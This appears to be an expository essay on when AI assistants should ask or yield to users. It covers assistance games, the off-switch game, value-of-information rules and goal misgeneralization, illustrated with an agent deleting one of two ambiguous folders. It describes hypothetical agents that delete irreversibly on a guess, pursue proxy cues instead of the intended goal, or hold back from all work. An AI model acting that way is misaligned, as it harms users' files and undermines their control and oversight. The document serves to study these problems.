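# Cue-driven and uncertainty-driven deference in trained AI assistants

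## Helpers that are unsure of the goal

AI assistants act for people whose wishes they know only in part. When several goals fit a request, an assistant can defer, which means asking the person or leaving the decision to them instead of acting on its own best guess. In uncertainty-driven deference, the assistant defers because it is uncertain about the goal. In cue-driven deference, it defers because of a hesitation cue (an outward sign that the person is unsure, such as a pause, a hedge or a changed mind), regardless of its own uncertainty. People who give unclear instructions often sound unsure too, so the two rules mostly produce the same behaviour in ordinary use.

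Suppose two users each tell a file-management agent to delete "the old project folder", and two folders fit that description equally well. One belongs to a project that ended two years ago, and the other is an early version of a project still under way. The first user types the request flatly. The second types "um, delete the old project folder, I think, yeah, the old one". The extra words point to neither folder, so the agent has the same information about which folder each user means. If it asks the hesitant user but picks a folder for the confident one, it is responding to tone, and the confident user has an even chance of losing the wrong files.

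### The assistance game

The usual formal model of a helper in this position is the assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition; the title was their name for the game. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world. Here a state is the contents of the disk.
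- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot (the agent). The user can type, pause or answer; the agent can search, ask or delete.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present one and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible goals. A goal parameter θ stands for one of them, so the folder request has two: θ₁ for the finished project and θ₂ for the early version.
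- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which depends on θ. Both players receive the same number.
- P₀(s, θ), the distribution that supplies the starting state and the goal, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start the human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), the discounted sum of rewards over the whole game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks on a game of this kind set in Minecraft, where the assistant's policy takes in the history of states and actions so far, but never θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward already gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so a designer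 need not add either as a separate objective. Asking a question takes a moment of the user's time, and is worthwhile when the answer leads to a sufficiently better action.

Since the agent cannot see θ, it works from a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal. Whatever the person does updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, θ)

The new probability of a goal is proportional to the old one times the chance that a person with that goal would have acted this way. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) give the example of a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. Both shapes need the first block the person puts down, so the likelihoods are equal and the robot's belief doesn't change. Later the person places a block at the side. This is the only best move for the first shape, so its likelihood is 1, but it is one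 of two equally good moves for the second, so its likelihood is 1/2. A robot that started at even odds now gives the first shape a probability of 2/3. A robot that started at 1/4 reaches only 2/5, so its best guess is still the second shape.

The request to delete "the old project folder" resembles that first block, because the user would have typed it whichever folder they meant. Likewise, if the user is equally likely to pause with an "um" over either folder, the pause doesn't change the helper's estimate of which one they meant.

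Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the goal. An ideal helper can therefore take a pause into account, but only because the pause changes that belief. The result describes the best policies, not necessarily the ones that training finds, and it assumes that θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a wider version in which each player may see only part of the world. The folder case leans toward this version, since the user may have forgotten that the second folder exists.

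### Ambiguity, uncertainty and entropy

A common measure of how widely a belief is spread is its entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

With two folders at even odds, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. If the agent puts 90% on one folder and 10% on the other, entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and at complete certainty it is zero. Some authors use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. Entropy doesn't measure what is at stake. If the two folders were exact copies, the belief would still have a full bit of entropy, but knowing which one the user meant would not help. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticize assistants that choose questions by how much entropy they remove for this reason. Their agent asks only when it estimates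 that the answer will improve the outcome by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Entropy measures how unsure the agent is, while goal ambiguity is the number of different goals that fit everything the person has said and done, whether or not the agent notices. If two folders match a request and the agent stops searching at the first, its entropy is zero even though two goals are possible. An agent can also be unsure about a clear request, for example when the user gave the full path an hour ago in a message that has since dropped out of the agent's memory. Current models do show gaps between ambiguity and uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), look-alike pieces in a puzzle task raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty.

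### Asking and yielding

Deference takes two forms, which require different things from the person. An agent can ask a question before acting, such as "There are two folders that match. Which one?" It can also yield, which means letting the person decide, stop or correct the action. For example, it might announce that it is about to delete the early version and then wait for a reply. A user who does not remember the other folder may approve the deletion, whereas they would learn from the question that two folders match.

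The formal model of deference comes from the same Berkeley group that defined the assistance game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let the plan go ahead or press the off switch. They conclude that the robot has reason to wait because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and assumes the human will choose well given those preferences. The reason weakens if either condition is missing. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little to gain from offering the child an off switch, because a toddler can't be relied on to choose well.

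Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version of the game allows both kinds of deference. The assistant may ask before it acts, and in one variant the user may correct it afterwards. A wrong answer to a question is easy to correct afterwards because the user can reject it. Correction comes too late for a permanent deletion, so the assistant has to defer by waiting before it deletes anything.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

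The failure to defer properly discussed here is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although its training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions. In the new situation, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The paper excludes systems that merely break down or act at random. It also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designers wrote the wrong reward and the system exploits the mistake.

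In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in CoinRun, a platform game with obstacles and enemies. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent kept its skill at dodging obstacles but still ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned the one that was apparently easier to learn.

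Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran right, sometimes bumped into the coin on the way, and did not turn back when it missed. An assistant's record of asking at sensible moments could mislead in the same way if users happened to be hesitant when their requests were unclear.

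Definitions differ on whether a habit of asking when somebody says "um" counts as pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour amount to doing some task well, not that the system represent a goal internally, and their cases include a language model that asks needless questions ("What's 6?"). Langosco and colleagues give a stricter formal definition, under which the agent's behaviour must be better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed, unoptimized policy, which they call a device. A reflexive response to hesitant words might not meet that definition, while an assistant that reliably works to relieve a user's doubt, by whatever question suits the case, would be more likely to meet it. The distinction makes no difference to a user who has lost a folder. The looser definition is more useful for assistants because it can be applied to their behaviour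 without first settling what goes on inside them.

### The worry, stated exactly

The worry is that an assistant trained on a correct assistance-game reward, one that rewards what the person really wants in every episode, may still learn cue-driven deference. If only how hesitant the person sounds changes, while the state of the world and everything that bears on the goal stay fixed, an assistant with uncertainty-driven deference behaves as before. One with cue-driven deference asks when the person sounds hesitant and goes ahead when they don't.

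Most language-model assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training discourages clarifying questions. An assistance game with the correct reward removes that obstacle, but it does not determine how the trained network decides when to ask. The theorem about beliefs does not help, since a network need not contain anything like b(θ). Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of networks on a shared reward in a small grid world. One network knew which objects to collect; the other did not, and was given no explicit belief. In one experiment the second network still learned to ask by moving into its partner's field of view, and the partner answered by stepping closer only if the object was worth collecting. In another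 experiment ten people replaced the partner, and the assistants inferred the wrong object 12% of the time. The researchers attributed this to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistants had adapted to the signals of the partner they trained with. These experiments did not involve hesitation, but they show that a correct shared reward can produce a helper whose reading of people is tied to its training partner.

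*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma about an intended objective and a rival whose optimal policies are the same in every training situation but differ greatly elsewhere. Training may then produce a capable agent that pursues the rival, though the lemma doesn't establish that it will. The lemma also assumes that the two objectives tie exactly in training, whereas hesitation and unclear goals usually, but not always, go together.

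Several kinds of behaviour resemble the problem but are simply incompetence. An agent that never notices the second folder will delete the first match whether the user is hesitant or confident. Another agent may hold back from everybody. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement-learning method produced Minecraft assistants that built almost nothing of the house their partner wanted, apparently because early guesses about where blocks belonged mostly lost reward. Such an assistant is cautious in a sense, but its caution does not vary with hesitation or uncertainty.

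An agent can reasonably use a user's hesitation as evidence. If the agent has not yet searched the disk and the user stumbles over the folder's name, it is more likely that several folders match. The user may also be unsure about deleting anything, so the agent's belief gains a third possible goal, which is to leave both folders alone. Asking that user more readily can then be reasonable, and the deference is still uncertainty-driven, with the cue as one input among others. Asking more readily because of hesitation stops being reasonable once other evidence has settled the matter, for example when the user has confirmed both the exact path and that they want the folder deleted.

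The confident user's case is therefore more informative. Asking the hesitant user a question has an innocent explanation. If the agent has found both folders and can tell that both fit, deleting one at once for the confident user is much harder to explain innocently, because a firm tone doesn't show which folder the user means.

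## When a helper should ask or yield

If a user asks an agent to delete a folder and two folders match the request, whether the agent should ask which one depends on how likely each is to be the one the user meant, how bad a wrong deletion would be, and how much a question would bother the user. Decision theory combines these factors into a rule for when to ask, and a similar calculation shows when to yield. In both cases, a person's hesitation matters only as evidence about their goal or about how reliable their judgement is.

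### The value of an answer

Suppose that deleting the right folder is worth +10 to the user, deleting the wrong one −30, doing nothing 0, and being interrupted by a question −1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the likelier folder. Deleting that folder at once has an expected value of 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30. If the user knows which folder they mean, the agent deletes the right one after hearing the answer, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 for any p. Deleting at once is better than asking only when 40p − 30 > 9, or p > 0.975. Below that, the agent should ask. At even odds, deleting is worth −10, doing nothing 0 and asking 9.

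Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general form of this rule, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, to language-model agents. Under a belief b, the best action available now is worth

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the goal is θ. A question q can bring several answers y, and each answer would leave the agent with a new belief b_y. The net value of asking is then

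Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

which is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost c of the question. The agent works this out for every question it could ask. It puts the best one to the user if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

In the folder case, if the right deletion gains G, the wrong one loses L, and G is more than c, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c/(G + L). With the numbers above, that threshold is 1/40, or 0.025. If deleted folders went to a recycle bin, so that a mistake lost only 2, the threshold would be 1/12, and the agent could go ahead once its belief reached about 0.917. This is why Dong and colleagues criticize assistants that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which someone has to retune for every task and every penalty for asking.

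Entropy is no better as a trigger for asking. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.81, but the net value of asking stays at 9 because the agent's best alternative throughout that range is to do nothing. Above 0.75, the net value falls to 3 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.975.

Some questions are useless however uncertain the agent is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proves that a question has no positive value as information if the answer would not change the agent's belief, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. "Are you sure?" has no such value when the user would say yes to either folder. An agent may also know exactly which folder the user means and still need to ask, because it lacks permission to delete anything. That need does not depend on uncertainty about the goal or on the user's tone.

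Dong and colleagues applied the formula by having a language model assign probabilities to the possible goals, predict the replies to a candidate question, and re-estimate the probabilities after each reply. They tested this with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal in the guessing game, so the method had to respond to stakes. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the calculation can only be as good as the probabilities it uses. If the rule had used the uncertainty that models stated in the puzzle task of Poelitz and colleagues, it would have led to hardly any more questions about the look-alike pieces.

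### Hesitation as evidence

Hesitation can legitimately affect this calculation by changing the helper's belief about the goal. With two possible goals, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds form, where the new odds of the first goal against the second equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the observation is under the first goal as under the second.

Suppose the agent has looked at the disk and believes with probability 0.99 that the user means the finished project's folder, so the odds are 99 to 1. Deleting it at once is worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9, so the agent should delete it. Now suppose the user pauses in the middle of the request. The agent knows from experience that this pause is six times as likely when the user means the other folder, perhaps because the early version has no obvious name and is harder to describe. The odds fall to 99 to 6, or a probability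 of about 0.943. Deleting is now worth only 7.7, so the agent should ask.

This is still uncertainty-driven deference, although an onlooker would see only an assistant that questions a hesitant user and goes ahead for a fluent one. The belief of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) was not far above the threshold of 0.975 (39 to 1). The assistant would have asked after any cue that was more than about two and a half times as likely if the other folder were the right one.

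People do read pauses in this way. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) describe a guard watching someone approach a locked conference room beside a lounge. The guard may conclude that a person who stops at the door for a long time wanted the conference room, and that one who walks past is more likely going to the lounge. The researchers tested the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to target positions. They recruited 100 people, excluded 5, and asked the rest to judge which of two targets a player was aiming for. The recordings differed either in the player's move at a key step or in how long the player thought before it. A long pause before a step that was obvious for one target should suggest that the player was aiming for the other.

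The same study timed people playing the puzzles themselves. On maps with one easy and one harder target, they averaged 2.84 seconds when aiming for the easy one and 7.75 seconds for the harder one. When the targets differed only in that one left two reasonable routes open, the averages were 5.94 and 6.83 seconds. With a gap of less than a second, a single pause would seldom be strong evidence, so a factor of six is high in that case.

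*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) describes a method that infers how a decision-maker values options from both their choices and their response times. One participant took 10 seconds over the quickest of 30 comparisons and 68 seconds over the slowest, and the method uses this difference to help estimate their preferences.

Once other evidence settles the goal, a cue such as a pause should no longer change what the agent does. This is called screening off. Suppose the user had earlier filed a written ticket naming the folder, making the odds 9,999 to 1 that it was the right one. The same pause is still six times more likely if the user meant the other folder, so it changes the odds to 9,999 to 6. The agent's belief in the named folder falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9994, deleting is still worth almost 10, and the agent should delete without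 asking. The pause would justify a question only if it were more than 256 times more likely under the other folder. An agent that asks anyway is either treating the pause as evidence that strong or responding to the pause itself.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their participants. People's judgements depended most on the player's moves and less on timing, which mattered especially when the moves were uninformative.

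Context can settle a vague request. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that infers a person's goal from their movements and words together. When someone asks for "the red key" and several keys are red, the assistant works out which key fits the route the person seems to be taking. An assistant that considered only the words would find the request ambiguous even when the person's movements make it clear. The researchers also warn that an assistant that treats its own past behaviour as evidence of the person's goal might notice that it has not moved so far and conclude that the goal requires no help.

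Their assistant also shows that a good belief about the goal doesn't by itself produce good questions. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost using a standard approximation, which assumes all uncertainty about the goal will vanish after the next step. Under that assumption, information has no value, so the assistant would never ask a question in order to learn something. The value-of-asking rule avoids this by comparing the agent's position before and after the answer.

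A confident tone usually doesn't change the helper's belief, just as an "um" doesn't when the user is equally likely to say it about either folder. If the user would have sounded equally firm about both folders, a 50/50 belief stays at 50/50, deleting is still worth −10, and asking is still worth 9.

### Yielding to somebody who knows

Yielding needs a separate calculation because the person responds to the agent's plan instead of naming the goal. Let U be the plan's value to the person. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U given the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and waits, a perfectly rational person who knows U allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

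Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Yielding to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain that its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, since the agent learns from the person's decision whether U is above or below zero.

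Suppose an agent plans to delete the finished project's folder and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the deletion is good. U is +10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad, so deleting at once has an expected value of 6 − 12 = −6. Without the option to yield, the agent would do nothing. If it yields, the person approves a good deletion and blocks a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

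Asking "Which one?" would be worth 9, even though the model applies a penalty of 1 for the question and none for waiting. A veto protects the early version, but the folder the user wanted to delete stays on the disk. Because the game ends after one round, an agent can't close the gap by treating the veto as evidence and proposing the other folder next.

### Yielding to somebody who may be wrong

The guarantee depends on a person who never errs. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the good deletion goes through only with probability 1 − e, and the bad one goes through with probability e. Yielding is then worth

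0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 30 × e = 6 − 18e

Once e passes one third, yielding is worse than doing nothing. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derive the general formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. It works for any belief the robot has about U and lets the person err at different rates on good and bad plans. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a version as simple as the folder case, with one probability that the person acts rationally and another for which action they prefer.

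The table below shows how the expected values change with the probability that the planned folder is the right one, keeping the payoffs the same. The last column gives the error rate at which deleting or doing nothing becomes as good as yielding.

| Probability that the plan is right | Delete at once | Yield to a perfect judge | Ask a user who knows | Highest tolerable error rate when yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
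| 0.50 | −10 | 5 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | −6 | 6 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9 | 0.03 |

At 0.99 the agent should yield only to a person who errs less than about 3% of the time. Yielding also scores highest in that row only because the model assigns no penalty to waiting. If an announcement interrupted the user as much as a question does, yielding would be worth 8.9 and the agent should simply delete.

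The tolerance for error is highest at 0.75, where deleting and doing nothing are equally good and the agent has no preference of its own to lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

where the slope is how steeply the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its value, and an override is a decision against the robot's own best guess. More uncertainty (a larger σ²) strengthens the case for waiting. A plan with a strongly positive or negative expected value weakens it, because an erratic person then has more to spoil. When μ is zero the second term disappears, and waiting is best for anyone whose decisions track the plan's value at all.

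At the other extreme, a robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. When the person has limited rationality, the robot keeps its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a proposal by Thornley under which an agent would accept shutdown without any uncertainty about its objective.

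Designers can make agents too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a population of customers and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

How people err matters as well as how often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. In their formula the person approves a plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, the user would wrongly block the good deletion about 27% of the time but approve the bad one only about 5% of the time, and yielding would be worth about 3.8. The formula suits someone who is careless with small things, but not a user who has forgotten that the early version exists, since forgetting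 is no rarer when the folder is valuable. If the user approves everything, yielding is worth −6, the same as deleting without asking.

A user who hesitates over which folder they mean may also be more likely to misjudge the agent's plan, which would make e higher. If the hesitation raises the agent's estimate of e from 0.1 to 0.4, the value of yielding drops from 4.2 to −1.2. The agent should then stop offering its plan for approval, whereas an agent that habitually defers to hesitant people would yield more.

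Whether the agent should ask instead of yielding depends on the question. An uncertain user can also answer wrongly, and an agent that deletes whatever folder the user names gets 9 − 40e. This falls faster than the 6 − 18e from yielding because each wrong answer leads to a wrong deletion. If the user errs 30% of the time on a bare "Which one?", asking is worth −3 and yielding is worth 0.6. If the agent instead lists both folders with their contents and last-opened dates, and the error rate falls to 5%, asking is worth 7. So hesitation may be a reason to ask more and yield less, as long as the question includes information that helps the person decide.

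The same arithmetic is a reason not to have an assistant save its questions for hesitant people. If confident users generally do know which folder they mean, their answers are the most reliable, and asking them at even odds is worth the full 9.

### When each side sees different facts

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but a user who has forgotten about a folder doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give the person and the assistant separate observations and look for the pair of policies that does best for both. They find that even a perfectly rational person should not always have the final say.

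Their main example also concerns a user who wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant sees which. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. Not running the code is worth 0.

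If the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 faces an equal chance of +3 or −5, so they refuse. A user on version 2.0 faces an equal chance of −1 or +5, so they approve. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, the user blocks modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, the best the two can do.

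In this solution, whether the assistant defers depends on the penalty for a mistake, not on its uncertainty. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about the version whichever code it has written, but it waits with modern code, where the penalty is large, and goes ahead with legacy code, where the penalty is only 1. A user who knows this policy can infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is modern.

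Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user already has all the useful information it has, and never needs to defer if it has all the useful information the user has. Between these extremes, giving the user better information can make the assistant defer less. In a second variant of the game, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant should wait for the user with both kinds of code, and the expected payoff is 1. When the user sees the full number, the assistant should wait with one kind and run the other at once, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. The full number lets the user veto only the one case that would crash, so the assistant does best by waiting only with the code that can cause that crash.

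Allowing limited communication can reduce deference in the same way, but if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is again an optimal policy in which it always defers. In the first game, if the assistant named the type of code before waiting, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, and the expected payoff would be 2. This is a reason for the folder agent to name both matching folders whenever it announces a deletion.

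These results describe ideal pairs of policies in a single round, with a rational person and free feedback. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work showed that the main results of the original game require free feedback. Some of the odd behaviour persists with a less ideal user. Even if the person infers nothing from the assistant's waiting, the assistant can still wait less when the person is better informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

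### Why the most uncertain moment may not be the one to ask

Stakes can reverse a ranking of questions by uncertainty. An agent with no idea which of two colour labels to put on an archive has one bit of entropy. If the right label is worth +0.5, the wrong one −0.5, and asking subtracts 1, the agent should pick a label without asking. If the same agent is 95% sure which folder to delete for good, its entropy is only 0.29 bits, but it should ask, because deleting has an expected value of 8 and asking has 9. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of agents on long tasks. They argue that the important question at each step is whether a wrong move there would change the outcome, and that the probability of the whole task failing is a poor guide to that.

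An agent may be able to search for missing information before asking for it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, ask a person who is not always available, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. In one example, the records hold the answer with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A failed search makes another search look less promising, but it doesn't make the agent any less sure of what the missing answer is.

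An agent should sometimes ask sooner because it has other work to do. Wang and colleagues compare two equally uncertain agents that lack the same information, one of which still has a unit of unrelated work left. Over a range of costs, the idle agent should search first and ask only if the search fails, while the busy agent should ask immediately because it can work while it waits. In their worked case, the chance that the person ends up answering a question rises from 0.5 with the idle agent to 0.75 with the busy one.

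When several agents share one person, which question the person should answer first depends on what other questions are waiting. In another example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. They prove that no score calculated from each task alone, whether of uncertainty or anything else, can always order the questions correctly.

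## How training can teach a helper to read hesitation instead

A trained helper does not have to make any of these calculations. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour earns a high reward, and any rule that leads to nearly the same actions as the calculations would will earn nearly the same reward. If users with unclear requests usually sound unsure, "ask when the user sounds unsure" is one such rule.

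Early in training, the agent might ask questions more or less at random. Asking a hesitant user which folder they mean would usually be rewarded, because most hesitant users in training have unclear requests. Asking a fluent user would usually interrupt them unnecessarily. The training algorithm would then make questions more likely after messages like those where asking was rewarded. Those messages had both a request that fits two folders and an "um", and the agent would get the same reward whichever one it responded to.

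The user's "um" is easier for the agent to use than its own uncertainty. To act on its uncertainty, the agent has to search the disk, check each folder against the request, notice that two of them fit, and keep track of that until it decides what to do. To act on hesitation, it only has to spot a few words or a gap in the typing, and it needs no belief about goals. A network like AssistanceZero's takes in the interaction history, so if that history includes the user's pauses, the network can use them from the start. Once the agent asks at the right moment in nearly every episode, it has little more reward to gain from learning to act on its own uncertainty.

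A correct reward penalizes the agent whenever a confident user's request fits two folders and the agent doesn't ask which one, but this happens too rarely to matter much.

### An illustration with the folder payoffs

This example is invented for illustration, including its frequencies, and uses the folder payoffs from before. In half the training episodes, the request is ambiguous because two folders fit it equally well. In the other half, only one folder fits. The user hesitates in nearly all the ambiguous episodes and almost none of the clear ones. In 1% of all episodes, the request is ambiguous but the user doesn't hesitate, and in another 1%, the request is clear but the user hesitates.

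With these payoffs, asking a needless question in a clear episode loses 1. Failing to ask in an ambiguous one loses 9, because the best the helper can do without asking is leave both folders alone and score 0.

| Episode | Share in training | Share if independent | Reward for uncertainty-driven agent | Reward for cue-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two folders fit, user hesitates | 49% | 25% | 9 | 9 |
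| Two folders fit, user sounds sure | 1% | 25% | 9 | 0 |
| One folder fits, user hesitates | 1% | 25% | 10 | 9 |
| One folder fits, user sounds sure | 49% | 25% | 10 | 10 |
| Average in training | | | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Average if independent | | | 9.5 | 7.0 |

In training, the cue-driven agent loses about 0.10 of a possible 9.5 per episode, or roughly 1%. If hesitation and ambiguity are independent after training, it loses 2.5. An agent that asked every user would average 9.0 in both settings, which is worse than the cue-driven agent during training but much better afterwards.

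The training algorithm has little evidence for distinguishing a rule based on hesitation from one based on real ambiguity. Compared with not asking, asking a hesitant user a question gains 8.80 on average, and asking a confident user loses 0.80. If the agent sorted the episodes by real ambiguity instead, asking would gain 9 in the ambiguous ones and lose 1 in the clear ones. The episodes that expose the hesitation rule are also rare. A batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no confident user with an ambiguous request.

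In general, if hesitation and ambiguity don't match in a share d of episodes, split evenly between hesitant users with clear requests and confident users with ambiguous ones, the cue rule gives up 5d per episode. If all the mismatches in the 2% were hesitant users with clear requests, the rule would give up only 0.02 per episode, compared with 0.18 if they were all confident users with ambiguous requests. Adding hesitant users with clear requests to the training data does little to correct the rule, because needless questions reduce the reward only slightly.

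The table's figures for the cue-driven agent are favorable because they assume it notices that there are two folders and leaves both alone. An agent that stopped at the first match would delete that folder, which is worth −10 on average when the request is ambiguous. Its loss would be 0.20 per episode in training and 5.0 if hesitation and ambiguity were independent.

Such an agent may still do better in training than a more careful one. If searching for a second match used more than 0.20 worth of the user's time per episode, an agent that searched every time would earn less than one that listened for an "um". Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn more of the true reward if it is trained to pursue a proxy, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training.

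### Which rule the network ends up with

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A folder agent trained on many disks with many users would meet both. According to Langosco and colleagues, the outcome then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, their built-in tendencies to find some solutions more readily than others.

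Shah and colleagues describe the same situation as one in which two settings of a network's parameters both score well in training. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Two assistants trained on the same data with the same reward could therefore ask for different reasons. Shah and colleagues stress that both goals are possible and that their account doesn't predict which one a system will learn.

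The learned rule can also fall between the two. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always around, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to similar behaviour. When the agent ran for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem. An assistant might similarly respond partly to hesitation and partly to its own uncertainty.

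### Early experiments on asking and following

The three experiments closest to this problem date from 2019 and 2022 and used much weaker systems than today's. In all three, agents had to get information from someone else, though none tested hesitation.

In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested whether a language model would ask for information only when it needed it. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer.

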